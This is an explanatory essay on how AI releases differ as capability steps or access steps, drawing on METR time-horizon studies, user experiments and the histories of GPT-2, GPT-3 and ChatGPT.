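# Capability steps and access steps in public AI releases

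## How a release can change what AI does or who uses it

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on the web in November 2022. By the company's own account, ChatGPT was little more capable than models it already sold to programmers, but within months the chatbot had changed schools, markets and public policy.

A release can increase what AI can do or how widely it is used, though people often talk as if these were one quantity. A *capability step* is the increase in what the best model in a release can do, compared with the best model before it. An *access step* is an increase in how many people use an existing level of capability, or in how easily and cheaply they can use it. ChatGPT was mainly an access step because it gave the public a chat window for using abilities that had mostly been available through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model.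 Other releases have been mainly capability steps, introducing a new *frontier model* (a model at or near the highest capability reached so far) that only a small group of approved users could use. Many releases combine both steps to some degree.

### Counting users at each level of capability

Let N(c) be the number of people who use AI of capability level c or higher. N(c) never rises as c grows, because anyone who uses AI at a high level also counts at every lower one. It is zero above the level of the most capable model in use. A capability step extends the curve of N(c) to the right, to levels where it used to be zero. An access step raises the curve at levels where it was already above zero.

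To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and the best model on the market is at 60. One million people use it, and another 19 million use weaker models at level 40. Release A is a new model at level 70, which its developer gives to 200,000 of the people who already use the level-60 model. Release B makes the existing level-60 model free to anyone with a web browser. Fifty million people then use it, including all 20 million earlier AI users.

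| People who use AI at this level or higher (invented figures) | Before | After release A | After release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 40 | 20 million | 20 million | 50 million |
| Level 60 | 1 million | 1 million | 50 million |
| Level 70 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 |

Release A is a pure capability step and release B is a pure access step, but B will not feel like an access step to everyone. The 19 million people who moved from level 40 to level 60 suddenly had better AI, and another 30 million used AI for the first time. People who talk about a sudden leap in AI may be honestly describing what these users experienced, even though the frontier did not move that month.

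Different concerns also depend on different parts of the curve. A danger that requires only one skilled, malicious user depends mostly on where the curve ends, while pressure on homework or the market for translators depends mostly on its height.

This picture is crude because it treats capability as one quantity, when real models are much better at some tasks than others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but still fail at counting the objects in an image. A release can therefore be a large capability step for programmers and no step for somebody else. N(c) also counts people but ignores how much each person does. And a price cut changes N(c) only once new people start using the system, although how easy and cheap a system is to use is part of access from the first day.

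### Cheaper training moves both ends of the curve

The distinction has a forerunner in the economics of machine learning. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if AI systems needed less training data. Let f(d) be the performance a developer gets from an amount of data d. Tucker and colleagues assume that more data always helps, but that past some point each extra piece helps less. An improvement in data efficiency then has the same effect as giving everyone more data, so f(d) becomes f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d. In the simplest versions, g adds a fixed amount to d or multiplies d by a constant.

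That change has two effects. Reaching a given level of performance now takes less data, so more actors can do it. This *access effect* shifts the curve to the left on a graph of performance against data. A given amount of data also now yields higher performance. This *performance effect* shifts the curve upward.

Tucker and colleagues think efficiency gains can help large companies as well as small ones. An improvement that raises user engagement by 5% is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. Some products, such as driverless cars, are worth nearly nothing until they perform well enough, and an efficiency gain may bring only a few data-rich firms to that point. They also note that efficiency can make misuse easier. Deepfakes that needed thousands of hours of video would trouble few people, but one system at the time could make them from as few as 32 frames.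 Defenders gain access too, so the net effect depends on which side the technology favours in a given field and on how quickly people adopt the defences.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same two effects to the cost of computing. In their model, hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. Both have improved quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

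When training gets cheaper, the largest investor still reaches each new capability first, and others follow later, as long as performance has no ceiling. Suppose, with made-up figures, that better chips and algorithms cut training costs a hundredfold. A university group with 1 million dollars can now train a model that used to cost 100 million, but a company with 100 million dollars can train one that would have cost 10 billion, which nobody has yet built. Others do catch up on tasks that have a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. For general-purpose models, Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to be, if anything, larger than this simple model implies, because the biggest investors have also raised their budgets faster than others and can keep their best algorithms to themselves.

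Both papers concern who can *build* a system of a given quality, while an access step concerns who can *use* one. A company can take an access step overnight by dropping a waiting list, with no gain in efficiency. Falling costs make access steps affordable, but someone still has to decide to take them.

### The parts of access

Five things settle how many people can use a model that already exists:

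- Permission. A developer may open a model to all comers or only to users it has approved, and a government may forbid it.
- Price. The charge may be a subscription, a fee for each request, or nothing.
- Interface. An API is of use to people who write code. A chat window is of use to people who can type.
- Published weights. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the trained parameters of the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it.
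- Placement. A developer can put the model inside a search engine, an office program or a social network that people open every day anyway.

A release can remove some obstacles to using AI and leave others in place. Anyone can download a model with open weights for free and without permission, but running it may require hardware and skills that few people have. A chatbot can be free and easy to use but still reach only the people who look for it. Placing it in products people already use removes that obstacle.

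The parts also differ in whether a developer can take them back. A company can later raise a price, close an API or add a filter to its own product. But Pilz and colleagues point out that once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or control how they are used.

### Measuring capability

The usual measure of capability is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. The best models soon solve nearly all the problems in a set, and the next capability step then hardly changes the score. A score on one benchmark also does not convert into a score on another. Both problems make it hard to compare models released several years apart.

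In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, graded tasks by how long they take people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take from about a second to many hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, while making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) as the length of each task. AI models then tried each task about eight times.

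For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The S-shaped logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its *50% time horizon*. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Between those dates, the horizon of frontier models doubled roughly every seven months.

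A two-hour time horizon means that a model has about a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, and METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish much faster than people. The person used for comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelance contractor than to somebody who knows the project. The success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Anyone who needs reliability should use the horizon for 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter.

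METR's time horizon works less well for assessing a single release than for tracking the long-term trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift all the models together, so it would affect comparisons between neighbouring models less than the absolute numbers.

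Equal proportional gains in time horizon can reflect capability steps of different sizes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Readers therefore need to know a model's starting horizon to judge the size of the capability step behind a claim that it "tripled the horizon".

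Time-horizon estimates are less reliable for the years around ChatGPT's release. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models were no longer available when Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, so they used later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted the results at the original release dates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, among others, because they would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The estimates for this period can therefore show a trend, but not the precise effect of any single launch.

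Current frontier models pose the opposite problem because they have outgrown the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving at work that a computer can check, but when they designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful.

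That unevenness matters for the work METR's measure leaves out. METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, unlike most paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. Those ratios are not an error rate for METR, because the longer horizons were extrapolated rather than measured and the tasks differ. The direction of the gap is still believable, since Kwa and colleagues had themselves found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

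### Measuring access

Companies and researchers describe access with figures for users, price and depth of use. Users are the easiest to count. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Adoption had passed 50% of the population in some countries but probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A world total therefore doesn't show that some places have not yet had an access step of any size.

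A head count gives equal weight to someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays and an engineer who runs several AI agents all day. It also omits which model each person got, which N(c) depends on, because a company may serve a strong model to subscribers and a weak one to everyone else under the same product name. Price is public and precise, but making a model free doesn't by itself get people to use it. Depth of use (how often people use a model, for what, and with which features) comes closest to what matters for society, but it is the hardest to observe from outside because the companies own the logs. Where use is shallow, there is a growing *capability overhang*, which is the gap between what available models can do and what people do with them.

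### Where the line blurs

So far capability has looked like a property of the model and access like a property of its public. Neither is quite true.

*Post-training* follows the main training run and shapes how a model responds, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such methods along with other additions, such as web browsers, calculators and better ways of putting a question. They compared the additions by estimating the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much training computing a model would have needed to reach the same score without the addition. The gain was above 5 for most additions and above 20 for some, while the extra training typically used less than 1% as much computing as the original run. Asking a model to think step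 by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and needed no training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing to produce.

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers and ran no experiments themselves. They could often give only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. But their broad finding has held up. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from work done after the main training run.

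The most informative entry in the survey is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its gain in following instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the computing, but it showed no gain on many standard language tests. Whether it counts as a capability step therefore depends on the measure. A sensible reading is that the main training run had already given the model most of the ability, and post-training let people use it by asking in plain words. On that reading, the improvement is partly an access step, even though it happened entirely inside the model.

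The user's side is just as slippery, and two experiments put numbers on it.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the gain from a better model comes from the model itself. In December 2023, they showed each participant a target picture and asked them to write at least ten prompts to make an image generator reproduce it. The 1,893 people in the analysis were randomly assigned, without knowing which, to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another AI model silently rewrote their prompts. A program scored how closely each image resembled the target.

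People with DALL-E 3 got closer, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two causes, Jahani and colleagues took the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them again on DALL-E 3. The total gain then splits into

(old prompts on the new model − old prompts on the old model) + (new prompts on the new model − old prompts on the new model)

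The better model itself accounted for 51% of the gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, and changes in how people wrote their prompts accounted for the other 49%. The DALL-E 3 prompts brought no significant benefit when run on DALL-E 2, so the users' share of the gain depended on having the better model, not just on learning to write good prompts.

The third group's results show that an interface can change what users get from a model. Automatic prompt rewriting, the default for programmers using DALL-E 3, was supposed to improve the pictures, but it erased 58% of the gain from the upgrade because it added details that users had not asked for. These findings cover one upgrade, one kind of task and sessions of under half an hour, and the estimate of the users' share of the gain is much less certain than that of the model's. They don't justify assuming a half-and-half split between users and model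 for chatbots or programming.

In medicine, users did their part far worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted one of three chatbot models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

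When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

The transcripts show where the ability was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, and users then missed it in half of those. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models were also at fault. Two users described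 a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Nobody could have predicted this from the usual tests. On examination questions about the same conditions, models scored above 80% in several cases where people using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not predict which cases the real people would get wrong. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. That may not close the gap, because a model with better medical knowledge does not help a patient who omits the decisive symptom unless it also prompts the patient for it. The participants were also reading from a script and were not ill, which could have made their results better or worse than those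 of real patients.

Feedback is a likely reason people got so much out of DALL-E 3 and so little out of a medical chatbot. Someone using DALL-E 3 to copy a picture can see at once how far off the result is and change the prompt, but someone with a headache can't see how far off a chatbot's list of possible causes is. If this is right, giving ten times as many people access to the same model will produce very different amounts of usable capability in different fields, and N(c) will overstate the access step most where users cannot check the answers.

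### Two things a release can teach

Developers learn from a release how the model fails, what people try to make it do, and which safeguards hold. *Iterative deployment* is the practice of releasing models in a series to learn these lessons and apply them to the next model. The more the next model resembles the last, the more these lessons apply. The rest of society also learns from a release, by adjusting to the model's use. For example, teachers change how they examine students, banks change how they verify callers, and legislatures amend the law. *Societal adaptation* means the changes in habits, institutions, defences and law that reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of use.

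Developers can learn from a release under different conditions from those that lead institutions to adapt. A developer can learn a lot from a modest number of people, as long as they are ordinary users and someone observes them. Bean and colleagues needed fewer than 1,300 people to find a fault that benchmarks and simulations had missed. Schools don't rewrite their examinations because a few thousand programmers can pay to use a model by the request. Institutions mostly respond to what they encounter directly, and by then the access step has usually happened. Early warning could help. Pilz and colleagues argue that defences against a harmful capability depend on the time between its discovery by a leading developer and its spread to people who would abuse it. During that time, the developer may be the only one who knows of the need to prepare, which is why Pilz and colleagues also want governments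 to set up ways for developers to share what they find.

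## GPT-2 and GPT-3: new capabilities that few people could use

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI twice built a language model clearly stronger than its previous ones and then restricted access to it. It withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and kept a waiting list for GPT-3 from June 2020 to November 2021.

### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue coherently for a page or more. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions a little, with no training on those tasks. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored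 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post faked or abusive content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages, so it published only a much smaller version. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the full model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to talk. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Many of them thought the model was nothing special and saw the secrecy as a bid for publicity.

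In May OpenAI named its plan *staged release*. It would publish a family of models in order of size and study them between releases.

| Public release (2019) | Parameters | Size relative to the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November | 1,558 million | 2.0 times |

Outside researchers got the larger versions early. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news articles. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person picked out the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to GPT-2 with a human editor. In a later Cornell survey, which OpenAI reported in November, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of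 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working filter would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts raises 50,000 false alarms per million of them.

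OpenAI still published the full GPT-2 model in November. Its text was only slightly more credible to readers than that of the model half its size, and researchers could use it to improve detection of machine-generated text. OpenAI had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI finished its planned series of releases anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

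The lack of misuse is weaker evidence than it looks. Until November, only OpenAI and its partners had OpenAI's full model, so monitoring public use could show only what people did with the smaller ones. OpenAI also admitted it could not see every threat. The method also depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that when Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked after 12 days.

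GPT-2 eventually reached some of the public because other people built interfaces for it. One programmer put the released models on a website where anyone could try them. In December 2019, the startup Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure that initially ran on an OpenAI model older than GPT-3. Bicknell reports in *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* that 100,000 people played it in the first week, and that six weeks later it had over a million players. The game was an access step, but few of its players could have used the model for their work or homework.

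### Learning a task from the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The design had changed little, but the model was better at picking up a task from its prompt.

Until then, the standard way to get good results on a task was *fine-tuning*, in which engineers collect thousands of labelled examples and use them to adjust the model's weights. In *few-shot learning*, the user instead writes some solved examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and adds one unsolved case. The model answers by continuing the text. If θ stands for the weights, the model gives an answer y to a new question x with probability

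p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; θ)

where each pair x₁, y₁ and so on is a question with its answer. Fine-tuning looks for a new θ for every task, while few-shot learning keeps θ fixed and changes only the text that comes before x. With k = 0, the user gives just an instruction in plain language.

GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering a series of questions about a passage. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. When it answered trivia questions from memory, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several, which matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems working under the same conditions. Brown and colleagues also found that larger models often gained more from the examples than smaller ones. GPT-3 still struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But human evaluators had trouble telling its short news articles from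 real ones, which increased one of the dangers OpenAI had named in 2019.

The new ability also changed who could, in principle, use a language model. A shop that wanted to sort its customer complaints no longer needed a labelled dataset and an engineer to train a model on it. A page of examples might be enough, but the shop now needed permission to use the model.

### Two gates and a rule against open-ended chat

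In June 2020, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users through an API and did not publish the weights (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would pay for research, and the model was too expensive for most organisations to run themselves. With GPT-2 in mind, the company also wanted to be able to cut off customers who misused the model.

Developers needed an invitation to experiment with GPT-3, and then OpenAI's approval to release a product to the public. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered a product riskier if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

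Demand for the API far exceeded supply, and by September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access (OpenAI, 2020). *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported that in March 2021 more than 300 apps and tens of thousands of developers were using the model, which produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

OpenAI's rules were strictest for open-ended chatbots, the kind of product that later made the company famous. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a thread on its developer forum, someone asked whether open-ended conversational AI was allowed. The answer was no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice. Chatbots needed a clear business purpose or other clear value to the user. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that the ban on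 "non-platonic" replies made no sense for a character in a game, and that a rule change had stopped a product halfway through development. Another developer had more sympathy for the rules, having built a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters that gave good travel tips but also insisted that a racist word was not racist.

OpenAI enforced these limits. In September 2021, Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* reported that the company had cut off the game developer Jason Rohrer. One user had customised Rohrer's chatbot to imitate the user's late fiancée.

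In November 2021 OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries, crediting better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely (OpenAI, 2021). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that developers still needed approval for their products until October 2022 and had to register them until 9 November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared.

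### What OpenAI learned from its customers

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviewed nearly two years of the API. The company had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes other than those it had feared most. It had prepared for influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway opinion with misleading content, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with people acting out racist fantasies. Neither had featured as prominently in its risk assessments.

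As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study with longer outputs showed that the cap had little effect on violations of the company's rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that boost misleading content might be the greater danger.

OpenAI had at first treated GPT-3 as a research object and filtered less toxic material from its training data than it might have, so it filtered more for later models. It also built its own safety tests after finding that academic ones often missed the risks it saw in practice. And it learned that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, although InstructGPT had come out of its research on alignment, the work of making models do what their developers and users intend.

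This is good evidence that a limited release can teach a developer something useful, but much weaker evidence about how common each misuse is. OpenAI gave no count for any category, so a reader can't tell whether influence operations were rare or merely less dominant than expected. The customers also weren't a random sample. To use GPT-3, a propagandist had to get through a waiting list and then a review that covered end users, but they could download GPT-2 without either.

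### What the screened users could not show

OpenAI said in March 2021 that many of the developers using its API had no traditional background in software or AI. But all of them had applied for access and knew that the company might be watching, and most presumably had a project in mind. Their behavior could not show how people would use a general chatbot at home with nothing particular to build. OpenAI had banned open-ended chat because of the risk of attachment and of bad medical advice, and the ban also kept it from learning how often these problems would occur or what would reduce them.

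Latitude moved its game AI Dungeon to GPT-3 in 2020, which let ordinary players type whatever they wanted to the model. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* recounts that a new monitoring system found some players steering the game into sexual stories about children, and that OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says that the company agreed with the ban on such content but had so little time that it launched a rushed filter. Many players then turned against the game. This one consumer product exposed a form of misuse, a weak safeguard and a dispute over privacy and censorship. A panel of research partners would probably not have revealed all three.

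*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed addressing part of this problem by having a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access during a staged release. That would bring in a wider range of uses, and testers would not have to fear losing access for reporting unflattering results. It would still not reveal the effects that appear only when very many people use a model at once.

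Society had little to adjust to in these years. OpenAI had said in 2019 that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, and it wanted the staged release to give people time to discuss what such models would mean. Most of the adjustments it could point to came from specialists. Other AI groups held back their own large models, academics built detectors, and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, started work on norms for publishing research. Most members of the public encountered GPT-3, if at all, through another company's product, such as a search box or a summary of customer feedback. By 2022 OpenAI saw effects on work, mainly in copywriting and summarising, and thought they might already be significant in absolute terms, but it admitted that it did not understand the net effect.

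### Was the caution over GPT-2 a mistake?

OpenAI's 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a single jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it took this approach with GPT-2. It now sees progress as continuous and prefers to learn about the next system by deploying the current one.

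Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and was the first-listed author of its 2022 lessons, objected to the new account (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that the company had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2, releasing it in increments and sharing what it learned at each one, and that none of this rested on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that the new account set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps shipping unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

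The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. They justify the delay by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam, and they don't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. OpenAI is right that the caution was partly a rehearsal, since it called the decision an experiment and finished the release schedule when larger models were already public. But OpenAI could rehearse for stronger models without expecting them to come all at once, and in August 2019 it wrote that the problems would grow "over time".

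The two practices still differ. OpenAI had already trained the largest GPT-2 when it published the smallest, so what it learned during the staged release could affect how it released the larger models but not how it trained them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. The GPT-2 releases came close to this pattern, with each model two to three times the size of the last. GPT-3 was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and watching people use GPT-2 could have taught OpenAI little about how they would use a model that picks up new tasks from a prompt.

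## ChatGPT: an existing capability reaches the public

OpenAI started work on ChatGPT in early 2022 to improve its language models. A team wanted to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and expected conversation to supply constant feedback. As Kahn reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the data to train them and returned to the general one. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted that he had doubted it would work. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Brockman telling *Forbes*, "None of us were that enamored by it." On 30 November 2022, OpenAI put the chatbot on the web, free to anyone who signed up.

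### How little the model had changed

Three months later, four people who had helped build ChatGPT spoke to *MIT Technology Review* for Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that the models' raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that it was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI had before, and that the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, a scientist, said that the team had started with the same language model as InstructGPT, used a similar method and added some conversational data. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told investors in January 2023 that the model had been in the API for about ten months and he had expected someone else to build a chatbot on it.

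These statements are more believable because companies rarely gain by describing their most popular product as old technology. But the statements also supported OpenAI's view that the release carried little new risk, so they need checking against test results.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six OpenAI models on nine kinds of language task, using 21 datasets. It treated gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that OpenAI sold through its API from March 2023, as equivalent to ChatGPT. The table gives some of the models' scores, out of 100, on prompts with three solved examples. OpenAI had offered the first two models in the table since early 2022 and released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT.

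| Task | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 87 | 83 | 90 | 81 |
| Judging opinions in laptop reviews | 97 | 85 | 86 | 91 |
| Judging opinions in restaurant reviews | 98 | 92 | 93 | 95 |
| Finding names in news text | 55 | 62 | 58 | 58 |

The chat model did better than text-davinci-003 on the reviews and worse on the passages. Overall, Ye and colleagues found the two models similar on most tasks, but the chat model did worse at reading comprehension, labelling parts of speech and extracting relations between things named in a text. They suspected that the chat model was smaller, because OpenAI charged a tenth as much for it.

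Some of the gap comes from the scoring. The chat model tended to answer in full sentences, but the test gave full marks only for the exact word or phrase. Without examples of the expected format, it matched the reference answer exactly about 28% of the time, compared with 43% for text-davinci-003, though its sentences often contained the right answer. Adding examples to the prompt fixed much of this problem, but the chat model still scored lower. The scores for code-davinci-002 are also less reliable than the rest, because they come from only 100 samples per dataset.

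These were mostly tests of reading and classifying, and results on reasoning tests were different. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports in an appendix that text-davinci-003 improved greatly on text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and on Bamboogle, whose questions require the model to combine facts. So "not fundamentally more capable" is a fair description of ChatGPT's reading, but someone who compared its arithmetic reasoning with that of the best API model from the previous spring might well have seen a real advance. That advance was also available outside the chatbot, since developers could get text-davinci-003 through the API the same week.

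METR's time horizons show larger capability steps before and after the launch. In its original series, the horizon rose fourfold from 9 seconds for GPT-3, from 2020, to 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, then roughly eightfold to about 5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023. The later, larger set of tasks gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes. The original series dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, when the first models of that generation appeared, and has no separate entry for ChatGPT.

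The sizes of these two steps are rough estimates, partly because METR had to use stand-ins for the two older models. Kwa and colleagues also noticed a jump in success rates between their single-step tasks, all shorter than a minute, and their longer ones. GPT-3.5 falls in the range of the shorter tasks and GPT-4 in the range of the longer ones, so part of the eightfold rise may reflect the change in the kind of task. Still, there is no sign in these estimates that late November 2022 was a special moment for capability. The GPT-3.5 generation had arrived eight months earlier, and the general public had hardly noticed.

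### What changed for the user

The API charged for each request, but ChatGPT was free, so OpenAI paid for the computing. Altman put the cost at "single-digit cents" per interaction. Kahn estimated that this came to many millions of dollars a month, when OpenAI expected less than $30 million in revenue for all of 2022.

ChatGPT also required no programming, but neither did the Playground, an existing OpenAI web page where anyone with an account could type a prompt and read the result. The Playground looked like a laboratory tool, though, with sliders for technical settings, and few people outside the field had reason to know of it.

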